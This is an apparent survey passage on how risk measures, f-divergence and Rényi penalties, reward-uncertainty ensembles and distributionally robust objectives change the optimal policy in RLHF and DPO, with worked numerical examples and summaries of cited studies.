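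Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, prove the identity for control tasks with many steps. Their objective adds the log-probability of each action to the cost, and a uniform distribution replaces π0. Their risk parameter η equals θβ here, and their theorem covers every η above −1 except zero, where the objective is risk-neutral. Mild risk-seeking therefore also leaves the best policy unchanged. At θ = −1/β, every policy that gives all outputs positive probability scores exactly V. Below that value, a policy can raise its score without limit by making some output almost impossible.

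The theorem of Ito and Kashima also shows that one policy is optimal for every η if the controlled system responds deterministically. If the system responds at random, the best policy depends on η, because the controller can adjust its own randomness but not the system's.

### When the policy cannot reach π*

The choice of distance matters when training cannot reach π*. The best possible result is then the closest available policy, and the risk measure determines which policy is closest.

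Suppose the model can't tell B from C and always produces them in the ratio 3 to 1, as π0 does. At β = 1, the closest such policy to π* in KL divergence, which is the risk-neutral choice, is (0.917, 0.062, 0.021). The closest in order-2 divergence, which is the best policy for entropic risk at θ = 1, is (0.983, 0.013, 0.004). The risk-averse policy produces the harmful output C about a fifth as often as the risk-neutral one, because the order-2 divergence penalizes large density ratios more heavily and the risk-neutral policy makes C 22 times as likely as it is under π*.

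Ito and Kashima trained controllers for a simulated pendulum at several values of η and saw no significant differences during training. When they lengthened the pendulum without retraining, controllers with a larger η lost less performance. The simulated pendulum is deterministic, so the exact optimum should be the same for every η, and the differences probably come from approximation in the trained networks. The evidence is thin, since they tested one selected controller for each η. Training also failed when the magnitude of η exceeded 0.03, because the exponentials became numerically unstable.

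The order can also affect how training proceeds without changing the optimum. In *IRIS*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to tell human-written answers from those of its previous version, using an objective based on the Rényi divergence. They prove that the objective has the same optimum at every order. The order only sets how strongly each training step concentrates on a few samples. Their method adjusts the order during training, and it averaged 44.57% over ten benchmarks, higher than the self-play methods they compared it with.

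### Risk aversion on the raw reward

When the risk measure scores the raw reward and the penalty is KL, risk aversion does change the best policy. Its density ratio is

w = exp(u(r − t*)/β)/Z, with Z = E_π0[exp(u(r − t*)/β)].

Could a risk-neutral objective with a different f-divergence produce the same policy as a risk-averse one? With the penalty's strength included in f, the risk-neutral objective is E_π[r] − E_π0[f(w)], where w = π/π0. At the optimum, f′(w) = r − λ, where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Wu and colleagues prove this formula when π0 gives every output positive probability and f′ is invertible and undefined at zero. KL, forward KL and KL plus chi-squared satisfy the conditions on f. Chi-squared alone and total variation don't, and under chi-squared the formula fails for any output to which the policy gives zero probability.

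To find the matching f, we solve the risk-averse density ratio for r. For entropic risk, u(z) = (1 − e^(−θz))/θ, so

exp(−θ(r − t*)) = 1 − θβ log Z − θβ log w.

Taking logarithms and collecting the constants gives

f′(w) = −(1/θ) log(1 − κ log w), with κ = θβ/(1 − θβ log Z).

As θ tends to zero, f′ tends to β log w, which gives the KL penalty. For positive θ, f′ becomes infinite at w = exp(1/κ), so, unlike with the KL penalty, no output can become more than exp(1/κ) times as likely as it was under π0, however high its reward.

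The constant κ depends on how far the risk-averse policy moves. At the best t, u(r − t*) averages to zero under that policy. Averaging the identity β log w = u(r − t*) − β log Z therefore gives log Z = −KL(π‖π0), and

κ = θβ/(1 + θβ KL(π‖π0)),

where π is the risk-averse policy. In the example at θ = β = 1, this KL is 0.25, so κ ≈ 0.80 and no output can become more than 3.5 times as likely. Now take a prompt with the same three rewards but the reference probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The risk-averse policy is about (0.45, 0.55, 0), its KL is 1.01, κ is about 0.50 and the limit rises to 7.4. An engineer who picked the divergence that imitates θ = 1 on one of these prompts would have the wrong divergence on the other.

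Other utility functions have the same problem. In general, f′(w) equals u⁻¹(β log w + β log Z) plus a constant. If Z varies with the rewards, a single f can work for all rewards only if adding a constant to the argument of u⁻¹ changes its value by the same amount everywhere. Only a linear function has this property, and a linear u is risk-neutral. A single f can therefore replace a risk-averse u only if Z is the same for all rewards.

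### Exchanging divergences through the reward

The formula for f′ is one case of a general map between divergences. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive it in an appendix to a paper on training methods. An objective with divergence f₁ and reward r₁ has the same best policy as one with divergence f₂ and reward

r₂ = β f₂′((f₁′)⁻¹((r₁ − λ₁)/β)) + λ₂.

Here β again multiplies both divergences. The constant λ₂ has no effect on the policy, but λ₁ makes the probabilities sum to one, so it varies by prompt. Two outputs to different prompts can therefore need different transformed rewards even if their original rewards are equal.

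Zhang and Ba show how to convert between the two directions of KL. A forward KL penalty with reward r gives the same policy as an ordinary KL penalty with reward −β log(λ − r). This transform is convex, so it magnifies differences between high rewards. Replacing an ordinary KL penalty with a forward one requires a concave transform, which compresses those differences.

A concave transform is also what risk aversion applies to the reward. A divergence therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as risk aversion if its equivalent reward under KL is concave in r. By a short calculation, this happens when w f″(w) increases with w:

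- It is constant for KL.
- It increases for chi-squared (2w) and for KL plus chi-squared (1 + 2w).
- It decreases for forward KL (1/w) and for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL (1/(1 + w)).

In the example at β = 1, the best policy under forward KL is (0.810, 0.172, 0.017), which produces C about 18 times as often as the best KL policy. KL plus chi-squared is the divergence that limited over-optimization in the experiments cited by Wu and colleagues. Its concave transform flattens high scores, which may be part of the reason, but the theory here is not a test of that explanation.

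### An exact exchange with chi-squared

For chi-squared, the transform in Zhang and Ba's table is a logarithm, and this leads to a utility function for which Z never varies. Take u(z) = β log(1 + z/β) for z > −β, and minus infinity below that. Then exp(u/β) is just 1 + z/β, the best t is the mean reward under π0, and Z = 1. The density ratio is

w = 1 + (r − E_π0[r])/β,

which is also the best risk-neutral policy under the half chi-squared penalty with the same β. In the example at β = 5, both objectives give (0.696, 0.288, 0.016). The adversary in this risk measure pays β KL(π‖q), and its best choice against this policy is q = π0.

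A chi-squared penalty can replace risk aversion as long as no reward is more than β below the mean. At β = 1, C's reward is below this limit, so both policies give C zero probability. The risk-averse policy is then (0.889, 0.111, 0) and the chi-squared policy is (0.867, 0.133, 0). They differ because dropping C changes Z from 1 to 0.9.

Z stays at 1 for every reward function, provided that no output is dropped, exactly when g = exp(u/β) satisfies g − βg′ = c(g − 1) for some constant c. Every concave solution except the linear one falls to minus infinity at a finite loss, so for any other risk-averse u a fixed divergence cannot work on all prompts. For c between 0 and 1 the solutions are

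u(z) = β log((exp((1 − c)z/β) − c)/(1 − c)),

and the matching penalty is β KL(cπ0 + (1 − c)π‖π0)/(1 − c)². This is the KL divergence of a blend of the policy and the reference model. It tends to the ordinary KL penalty as c falls to 0 and to half chi-squared as c rises to 1.

### A Rényi penalty that cancels entropic risk

We can also keep the entropic risk measure on the raw reward and change the penalty until the best policy is the risk-neutral one. Ito and Kashima show that a controller with entropic risk on its raw cost and a Rényi entropy bonus has a best policy of the usual exponential form. Translated to a penalty relative to π0, for 0 < θβ < 1, their result says that

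U_π(r) − (β/(1 − θβ)) D_(1−θβ)(π‖π0)

has its maximum at π* ∝ π0 exp(r/β). The translation follows from Hölder's inequality, a generalization of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

At θ = 0.5 and β = 1, the penalty is a Rényi divergence of order ½ with strength 2. The best policy is (0.844, 0.155, 0.001), the same as for ordinary RLHF at β = 1, and its score is 0.53. A Rényi divergence of order below 1 penalizes large density ratios less than KL does, which offsets the risk aversion. The two effects cancel exactly for every reward function and prompt, so adopting both the risk measure and the Rényi penalty leaves the trained policy unchanged.

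### Lowering β instead

Risk aversion usually makes a policy more concentrated, and so does a lower β, which raises the question of whether changing β would be enough. For two outputs with rewards r₁ and r₂, the β that gives a risk-neutral policy the same relative probabilities as the risk-averse one is

β (r₁ − r₂)/(u(r₁ − t*) − u(r₂ − t*)).

In the example at θ = β = 1, A and B need a β of about 0.69, while B and C need about 0.03. Because u is steeper at low rewards, the pair with lower rewards needs a lower β, and no single β fits both.

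The best compromise, β = 0.58, gives a risk-neutral policy of about (0.918, 0.082, 0.00003), which scores 0.581 on the risk-averse objective, close to the maximum of 0.586. However, the right β changes with the prompt. With reference probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), matching the risk-averse policy on A and B requires β = 1.14, above the original 1, because the risk-averse policy separates A from B less than the risk-neutral policy does at β = 1.

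For CVaR, lowering β to τβ can replace risk aversion exactly when clipping the reward at t* has no effect. In the original example at τ = 0.2, t* is the highest reward, so clipping changes nothing and the policy equals the risk-neutral policy at β = 0.2. With reference probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), t* is 0, and A and B have the same clipped reward. The best policy is then (0.25, 0.75, 0), which drops C but keeps A and B in their original ratio of 1 to 3. The risk-neutral objective doesn't produce this policy at any value of β.

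### Small changes

If the rewards vary little compared with β and 1/θ, the differences between smooth risk measures and between smooth divergences mostly disappear. Near w = 1, every smooth f-divergence is approximately ½f″(1) times the chi-squared divergence. Correspondingly, every smooth optimized certainty equivalent is approximately

U(r) ≈ E[r] − (θ/2) Var(r), with θ = −u″(0).

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) expands the expected cost under the adversary's worst-case distribution. With a smooth divergence penalty of strength 1/δ, this cost is the mean plus (δ/f″(1)) times the variance, up to terms smaller than δ. The certainty equivalent has half that coefficient because it also includes the penalty. For the reference model at θ = 0.01, the adversary lowers the mean reward from 0.2 to 0.178 and the certainty equivalent is 0.189, which agrees with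 the formula to three decimals. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) concludes that a robust problem with a small robustness parameter is almost the same as a mean-variance problem, and that other features of the reward distribution matter less.

The same expansion shows which divergence can stand in for a given amount of risk aversion. Normalize f so that f″(1) = 1, and let d be the reward minus its mean under π0 and σ² its variance. The best risk-neutral policy under the penalty βD_f has density ratio

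w ≈ 1 + d/β − ½ f‴(1) (d² − σ²)/β².

Expanding the risk-averse policy under a KL penalty gives the same expression, with f‴(1) = θβ − 1. This is −1, the value for KL, when θ = 0, and 0, the value for half chi-squared, when θβ = 1. To this order, risk aversion has the same effect as changing f‴(1), and the value needed is the same for every prompt.

For example, when β = 20 and θ = 0.05, the exact risk-averse policy is (0.6240, 0.2969, 0.0791) and the half chi-squared policy is (0.6240, 0.2970, 0.0790). The risk-neutral KL policy is (0.6229, 0.2963, 0.0809), which is noticeably further from the exact policy.

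The approximation gets worse as the rewards spread out. At θ = 1, the mean-variance formula gives the reference model a certainty equivalent of −0.88, but the exact value is −1.79, because the variance understates the effect of a rare loss as large as C's. The approximation also fails for risk measures that aren't smooth, such as CVaR. When the rewards double, CVaR's gap from the mean doubles, but a variance term would quadruple.

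The mean-variance formula is also a poor training objective. It is not monotone, and according to *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016), it is in general neither convex nor coherent, whereas the robust objective it approximates is coherent and penalizes only downside risk.

The table lists the exchanges. Unless a row says otherwise, the penalty is KL with strength β.

| What the risk measure scores | Replacement | Is the exchange exact? |
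|---|---|---|
| Regularized return, π* within reach | The risk-neutral objective, unchanged | Yes, for every risk-averse U |
| Regularized return, entropic risk, π* out of reach | Rényi distance to π* of order 1 + θβ instead of KL | Yes |
| Raw reward, entropic risk | f′(w) = −(1/θ) log(1 − κ log w) | On one prompt, since κ varies |
| Raw reward, u(z) = β log(1 + z/β) | Half chi-squared with the same β | Yes, if no reward is more than β below the mean |
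| Raw reward, entropic risk, Rényi penalty of order 1 − θβ | Risk-neutral objective with a KL penalty | Yes, for 0 < θβ < 1 |
| Raw reward, CVaR | KL with strength τβ | Only if t* is the highest reward |
| Raw reward, any smooth u | Any smooth f with f″(1) = 1 and f‴(1) = θβ − 1 | No, but close when rewards vary little |

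## What becomes of the equivalence in direct preference optimization?

The equivalences between risk aversion and divergence penalties assume a known reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on human comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Changing the divergence changes only the loss on each pair of outputs, and risk aversion on the regularized return does not change that loss. Risk aversion on the raw reward is harder to handle because it adds a constant to the loss, and that constant depends on the whole distribution of outputs.

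### The implied reward

DPO inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives the reward identity used earlier:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + V.

Computing V would require an average over all possible outputs, which nobody can do for text. But V is the same for every output to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, V therefore cancels:

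P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log w(y₁) − β log w(y₂)), with w = π/π0.

Training uses the same loss as for a reward model, −log of this probability with y₁ as the chosen output, and requires no sampling from the policy.

In the three-output example at β = 1, the best policy has log density ratios of 0.34 for A, −0.66 for B and −4.66 for C. Adding V = 0.66 recovers the rewards 1, 0 and −4, but V isn't needed to predict that 73% of people prefer A to B and 98% prefer B to C, because the gaps of 1 and 4 are enough. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) state the converse, that the preference odds, the reference model and β determine the ratio of any two of the policy's probabilities, and so the whole policy. In the example, multiplying the odds of 2.72 to 1 for A over B by the reference ratio of 0.6 to 0.3 gives the best policy's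 ratio of 5.4 to 1.

Every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward, namely β log w, so the loss is a valid Bradley-Terry fit even early in training. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object in *f-PO* that the inversion holds only for an optimal policy, and that a model early in training is not optimal. Their objection matters when the model cannot match all the preferences, because the policy that fits the pairs best may not have the highest RLHF score.

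### Other divergences

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended the inversion to f-divergences in *Beyond Reverse KL*, a method they call f-DPO. The previous section's condition for the best policy, with a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0 added for each constraint π(y) ≥ 0, is

r(y) = β f′(w(y)) + λ − μ(y).

The multiplier μ(y) is zero for any output with positive probability. If f′ has no value at w = 0, as with KL, the best policy gives every output positive probability and μ vanishes. The constant λ is the same for all outputs, so it cancels in a pair just as V did, and the loss is

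−log σ(β f′(w(y₁)) − β f′(w(y₂))).

The implied reward is −β/w for forward KL and β log(2w/(1 + w)) for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, each plus a constant. Under forward KL at β = 1, the best policy in the example has implied rewards of −0.74, −1.74 and −5.74, so the gaps between them are again 1 and 4.

Wang and colleagues first write the optimal policy with a normalizer Z outside the inverse function, as π0 (f′)⁻¹(r/β)/Z. Solving this for r gives β f′(Zw), where Z cancels for KL but not for other divergences. The policy formula is not the optimum in general. For forward KL, it gives A a negative weight and B an infinite one. Adding 10 to every reward would also change the policy it gives, although the best policy would stay the same. The correct constant goes inside the inverse function, as in the later result of Wu and colleagues, who note that it absorbs any reward shift that depends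 only on the prompt.

The chi-squared divergence does not satisfy the condition on f′. Under the half chi-squared penalty with β = 1, a policy can imply a reward gap of 4 between B and C only if its density ratio for B is at least 4, but B's reference probability of 0.3 limits that ratio to 3.3. No policy can therefore match the 98% preference, and minimizing the pair loss need not produce the best policy under the penalty.

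### Risk aversion on the raw reward

The risk-averse policy under a KL penalty satisfies Zw = exp(u(r − t*)/β), so its implied reward is

r(y) = t* + u⁻¹(β log(Z w(y))).

Subtracting one reward from the other in a preference pair cancels the threshold t*. If u is linear, log Z is an additive constant, so it cancels too. For any other u, Z stays inside u⁻¹ and affects the difference between the rewards.

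For entropic risk, Z enters only through the constant κ from the previous section, which varies from prompt to prompt, and the loss on a pair is

log(1 + [(1 − κ log w(y₁))/(1 − κ log w(y₂))]^(1/θ)).

If a practitioner treats κ as a hyperparameter and tunes it, the loss is exactly the f-DPO loss for the divergence that imitated entropic risk in the previous section. Tuning κ therefore selects a divergence rather than a level of risk aversion for a given β.

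In the original example, κ = 0.8 is the right value at θ = β = 1. On the prompt with reference probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the loss with the same κ is lowest at a policy of about (0.30, 0.70, 0), whereas the risk-averse policy is (0.45, 0.55, 0). The first policy is optimal for θ = 1 on this prompt only if β is about 3.1. So when κ is fixed, the product θβ can change from prompt to prompt.

The alternative is to estimate the normalizer. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) describes two ways to do this when the data include rewards. One is to train a second network to predict β log Z, which the paper describes as unstable, and the other is to estimate Z from the data. For entropic risk, log Z equals −KL(π‖π0) at the optimum, so we could estimate it by averaging log(π0/π) over several outputs sampled from the policy, but this requires the sampling that DPO avoids.

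Even with a perfect estimate, the preferences can fail to determine a single policy. Suppose the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let θ = 5 and β = 0.3. Policies that succeed 20%, 83% and almost 100% of the time all imply a reward gap of exactly 1, so they fit the preferences equally well. Their scores on the risk-averse objective are 0.03, −0.09 and 0.31. The first policy is a local maximum of that objective, the third is the global maximum, and the second is the minimum between them, but the pair loss cannot distinguish the three.

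These formulas apply to a risk measure on the reward of a whole output, so they do not cover *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), which works token by token, or methods in which an adversary reweights the preference pairs.

### Risk aversion on the regularized return

Applying the risk measure to the regularized return instead leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the implied reward and the DPO loss are the same for every risk-averse U.

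When the model cannot reach π*, the risk measure affects only the distance from π to π*, and DPO measures the misfit on preference pairs instead of that distance. Han and colleagues, by contrast, minimize an f-divergence from the policy to π*. At β = 1, their α-divergence with α = −θ is an increasing function of the Rényi divergence of order 1 + θ, so on a single prompt it ranks policies exactly as entropic risk on the regularized return does.

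Han and colleagues' full method needs a reward for each output and several outputs per prompt. Their simplified version for ordinary preference pairs replaces the rewards with labels near 1 and 0. Kim and colleagues show that this substitution can move the optimum. Under their version of the loss for the Jeffrey divergence (the sum of KL in both directions), the best prediction for A over B in the example is 64% instead of the true 73%.

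### Can preferences reveal an attitude to risk?

Ordinary preference data consist of choices between two definite outputs, so they do not include choices that involve gambles, where attitudes to risk appear. One such choice is between a sure B and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. With the example's rewards, B has a reward of 0 and the gamble has a mean of 0.5, so a risk-neutral person takes the gamble. Its entropic certainty equivalent at θ = 1 is −1.76, so a person with that risk aversion takes B.

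The Bradley-Terry model turns choice frequencies into reward differences on a fixed scale. If we also knew which policy someone considered best for a given π0 and β, we could work out the shape of u from u(r − t*) = β log w + β log Z. For the risk-averse policy at θ = β = 1, log w drops by 1.46 from A to B, where the reward drops by 1, and by about 124 from B to C, where the reward drops by 4. The steeper slope at low rewards indicates a concave u.

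This inference depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Ordinary risk-neutral DPO would produce the same policy if 81% of people preferred A to B and nearly everyone preferred B to C. If the model is wrong about how choice frequencies relate to rewards, curvature in the annotators' choices is indistinguishable from curvature in u.

Even a small change to the noise in the model changes the scale. With Gaussian instead of Gumbel noise, preferences of 73% and 98% imply that the gap from B to C is 3.4 times the gap from A to B, rather than 4 times. For A against C, the Gaussian model predicts 99.7% and the Gumbel model 99.3%, so telling them apart would take roughly two thousand comparisons of A and C.

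### What f-DPO did in experiments

Wang and colleagues tested six penalties on Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. The α-divergences interpolate between KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1. The team measured diversity using 25 generated responses per test prompt. Two years later, Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same base model and dataset. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the one people had preferred. The two studies report entropy, a measure of diversity, on different scales.

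| Penalty | Alignment accuracy, 2023 | Entropy, 2023 | Win rate, 2025 | Entropy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 52.0% | 2.72 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.1 | – | – | 47.5% | 3.13 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | – | – |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | – | – |
| α-divergence, α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | – | – |
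| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| Chi-squared | – | – | 53.5% | 2.37 |

In both studies, forward KL gave the most varied but lowest-quality responses. The other differences are less certain. All six accuracies from 2023 are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, KL beat Jensen-Shannon by a single pair. Kim and colleagues used 100 test prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and Jensen-Shannon's gain over KL is within that error.

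Kim and colleagues also used β = 0.1 for every divergence, although the penalties differ in strength at the same β. For small changes, the Jensen-Shannon penalty is half as strong as KL, and chi-squared, as they define it, is twice as strong. The comparison therefore reflects differences in both the shape and the strength of the penalties.

Wang and colleagues also compared f-DPO with PPO. On a film-review task with GPT-2-large, f-DPO reached higher reward for the same divergence from the reference model, although PPO had access to the true reward. On a separate set of open-ended questions judged by GPT-4, f-DPO was comparable to PPO or better. Jensen-Shannon did better than KL on these questions, reversing their order by accuracy. Wang and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning can raise a model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by at most an average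 of 2√(2 KL). Since calibration error cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 0.125, which is less than the 0.18 of the best policy in the example.

### Changing the target or changing the loss

Kim and colleagues point out that the optimal policy of f-DPO changes with f. Their method keeps the DPO optimum but changes how training approaches it. For each pair, it compares the odds that people prefer the rejected output with the odds that the policy implies. It penalizes the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which is the error of a straight-line approximation to a convex function h. For any h, the loss is lowest when the two odds agree, and h only sets how much weight each pair receives during training.

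In the dialogue test, their best version had a win rate of 57.0% and an entropy of 3.01, both higher than DPO's. On a summarization task, it won 61.0% of comparisons, while DPO won 47.0%. Since the exact optimum is the same, any real gain must come from limited model capacity or imperfect optimization.

Wu and colleagues analyse how quickly a learner can find the best policy for a given f when it collects preferences while it learns. In each round, their first algorithm fits a reward to all the preferences so far, adds a bonus for uncertain outputs and switches to the best policy for this adjusted reward. The total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds, measured on the regularized objective, grows only as log T for every f that meets the condition on f′.

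The bound depends on f through a constant, which a short calculation shows is the largest value of 1/(w f″(w)). It is 1 for KL, below 1 for KL plus chi-squared and at least 1 for forward KL. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bound is tighter for KL plus chi-squared, and their simulations with ten possible actions support this. However, doubling f also halves the constant, and doubling f is the same as doubling β, so part of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty. Each f also has its own objective and optimum.

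For the divergence that imitates entropic risk, 1/(w f″(w)) equals the adversary's density ratio divided by β. In the example at θ = β = 1, this quantity is largest for C, where it equals 126. A small error in C's estimated reward therefore changes C's log-probability 126 times as much as it would under KL. The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but if we extend it to these rewards, its guarantee is at least 126 times weaker than for KL. The guarantee is an upper bound, so this does not prove that learning is slower.

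## What if the adversary reweights reward models, prompts or preference data instead of outputs?

An adversary that reweights outputs starts from the policy, so its starting distribution moves with every training step. It could instead start from a belief about the true reward, the distribution of prompts, or a fixed dataset of human comparisons. The worst-case formula still applies, but training no longer moves the starting distribution. This changes both the objective and how hard it is to optimize.

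### Uncertainty about the reward

Suppose an engineer has a probability distribution over each output's reward instead of a single score. This belief might come from an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately. Entropic risk turns the belief into one number, the effective reward

r̃(y) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θr(y))],

where the average runs over the belief. If the belief is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ is exactly μ − θσ²/2. The best policy under a KL penalty has its usual form, with r̃ in place of r.

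Take two outputs, each with reference probability 0.5 and a mean reward of 1. The engineer is certain of the first output's reward and has a Gaussian belief with variance 2 about the second's. At θ = β = 1 the effective rewards are 1 and 0, and the best policy gives the outputs probabilities 0.73 and 0.27.

No divergence penalty on the mean reward can produce this policy. Every policy over these two outputs has a mean reward of 1, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and any divergence is smallest at π = π0. The best policy is therefore (0.5, 0.5) for every divergence and every β. A divergence depends only on π and π0, not on σ². The engineer would have to change the reference model by multiplying π0 by exp(−θσ²/(2β)) and rescaling.

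Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the pessimistic reward and an optimistic counterpart, β log E[exp(r/β)]. In the pessimistic case, an adversary picks a reward distribution for each output to minimize expected reward plus β times the distribution's KL divergence from the belief, which gives the formula above with θ = 1/β. The paper uses the same β for the adversary and the policy for simplicity, and notes that the two values can differ. Halving this shared β lets the policy move further from π0 and doubles the variance penalty.

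The optimistic version comes from treating training as Bayesian inference. Rewards are shifted so that the highest is zero, and an output then counts as "optimal" with probability exp(r/β). Averaging this probability over the belief and applying Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior, gives the optimistic reward. For a Gaussian belief it is μ + σ²/(2β), so the uncertain output has an optimistic reward of 2 and the policy reverses to (0.27, 0.73). A policy would behave the same way if it could choose each output's true reward along with the output, under a KL penalty on both choices, which no real policy can do. Averaging the ordinary RLHF objective over the belief gives the mean reward μ, because the objective is linear in r. The optimism therefore comes from the assumed probability exp(r/β) rather than from the uncertainty.

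The pessimistic formula also covers three rules for combining an ensemble's scores, which Coste and colleagues tested as separate heuristics in 2024. The effective reward approaches the ensemble mean as the adversary's penalty becomes very large, and the lowest score as the penalty becomes very small. Under a Gaussian belief, the effective reward is the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The variance rule can fail when the belief isn't Gaussian. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect response a score of 1 and two a score of −4, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 4. At θ = 1, the exact effective reward is −2.42 and the variance rule gives −2. At θ = 4, the exact value is −3.60 and the variance rule gives −8, which is lower than any model's score. They still recommend the rule for small ensembles, because statistics beyond the mean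 and variance are hard to estimate from a few models. Their paper contains derivations and this illustration, but no experiments on language models. None of the rules can detect an error that all ten models share, since the models would agree and the variance would be small.

### One reward model for all outputs

So far the adversary has chosen a reward separately for each output, so it can score one output with one reward model and the next with another. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses this kind of adversary. The method trains several DPO models, converts each into its implied reward with a correction term, and takes the lowest value for each output. The final policy maximizes the expected value of this minimum, minus a KL penalty.

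Alternatively, the adversary could choose one reward model for all outputs. If r_m is the reward under model m and p is the belief over models, the problem is

max over π, min over q of { Σ q(m) E_π[r_m] + KL(q‖p)/θ − β KL(π‖π0) }.

Suppose three outputs have equal reference probabilities, and two equally credible reward models score them (2, 0, 0.8) and (0, 2, 0.8). At θ = β = 1, an adversary that reweights the models separately for each output gives effective rewards of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.8, and the best policy is about (0.31, 0.31, 0.39), which favours the third output. If the adversary must use the same weights for every output, the effective rewards are 1, 1 and 0.8, and the best policy is about (0.355, 0.355, 0.29). This policy gives the first two outputs equal probability, so its mean reward is the same under both models and the adversary gains nothing by favouring either.

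This is the diversification that the convexity axiom favours, and it is why a policy never scores lower against the single-model adversary. The single choice also suits errors that affect many outputs at once. However, the adversary's weights depend on the policy's behaviour on every prompt, so the effective rewards for one prompt cannot be computed from that prompt alone.

### Robustness across prompts

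Standard RLHF also averages over prompts, so a model can score well overall but badly on a small class of prompts. A risk-averse engineer could instead take the KL-penalized objective on each prompt and maximize its certainty equivalent over the distribution of prompts.

If the policy is unrestricted, the ordinary RLHF policy remains optimal even when the adversary puts more weight on hard prompts. J_x never exceeds V_x, and a certainty equivalent is monotone, so U(J_x) ≤ U(V_x). The ordinary RLHF policy attains this bound because it reaches V_x on every prompt at once.

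When a model shares parameters between prompts, as real models do, an adversary that reweights prompts can change the optimal policy. Suppose a model must use the same output probabilities for two equally common prompts, the reference model gives outputs A and B half the time each, and β = 1. A scores 1 and B scores 0 on the first prompt, while A scores 0 and B scores 2 on the second. The risk-neutral policy, which maximizes the average objective, gives A 38% of the time and reaches 0.35 on the first prompt and 1.21 on the second. Maximizing the worse of the two values raises A to 67% and gives 0.61 on both prompts. A model that could treat the prompts separately would reach 0.62 and 1.43 whether it maximized the average or the worse value.

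Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train against an adversary that can choose any distribution over prompts within total variation ρ of the training distribution. They compute the adversary's weights from one sampled output per prompt, so an easy prompt can look hard if its output happens to be poor. With PPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the score on MT Bench, a test set outside the training data, rose from 59.9 to 61.6 at ρ = 0.1, but was between 59.4 and 59.6 at the five larger radii. These runs also used reward models trained robustly at the same radius, so the gain may come from either the reward model or the policy training.

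### Distributionally robust DPO

Distributionally robust DPO replaces the average loss over a fixed set of comparisons with the highest average loss under any distribution within some distance of that set. The adversary maximizes a loss instead of minimizing a reward, so the signs reverse.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a KL ball and a Wasserstein ball. The KL adversary can only reweight pairs that are already in the data. The dual of the KL problem includes a search over a temperature τ, but Xu and colleagues fix τ and weight each pair in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is its DPO loss. These are the entropic adversary's weights at θ = 1/τ, so in practice the method uses a KL penalty rather than a ball of fixed radius. Mandal and colleagues also apply their total variation ball to DPO, where the adversary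 moves a share ρ of the weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move between data points, so this adversary can alter the pairs themselves. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, state its dual for a ball of radius ρ with a transport cost c:

max over P of E_P[ℓ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E[max over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − γc(z′, z))] }.

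The multiplier γ sets the penalty for moving a data point z to z′. For a small radius, Xu and colleagues replace this problem with the DPO loss plus a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the engineer controls the prompts and responses and that only the preference labels need protection. If a share q of annotators prefers the first output of a pair, their adversary can replace q with any p in the chi-squared ball (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q). The worst case shifts the share by √(ρq(1 − q)) against the model's current preference, which adds a penalty proportional to the implied reward gap m between the two outputs.

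In the three-output example, 73% of people prefer A to B. With ρ = 0.1 the adversary lowers this to 59%, and the best implied gap between A and B falls from 1 to 0.37, while the gap between B and C falls from 4 to 2.75. The penalty is proportionally larger where people disagree more. If each pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1, so the ball contains a single point and the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

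Jian and Yang avoid this by letting the adversary flip up to a fraction ρ of each pair's labels. Plain DPO keeps widening the gap on a pair with one label, but their loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 at ρ = 0.1.

| Adversary's ball | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| KL, radius c | min over τ > 0 of τc + τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)] |
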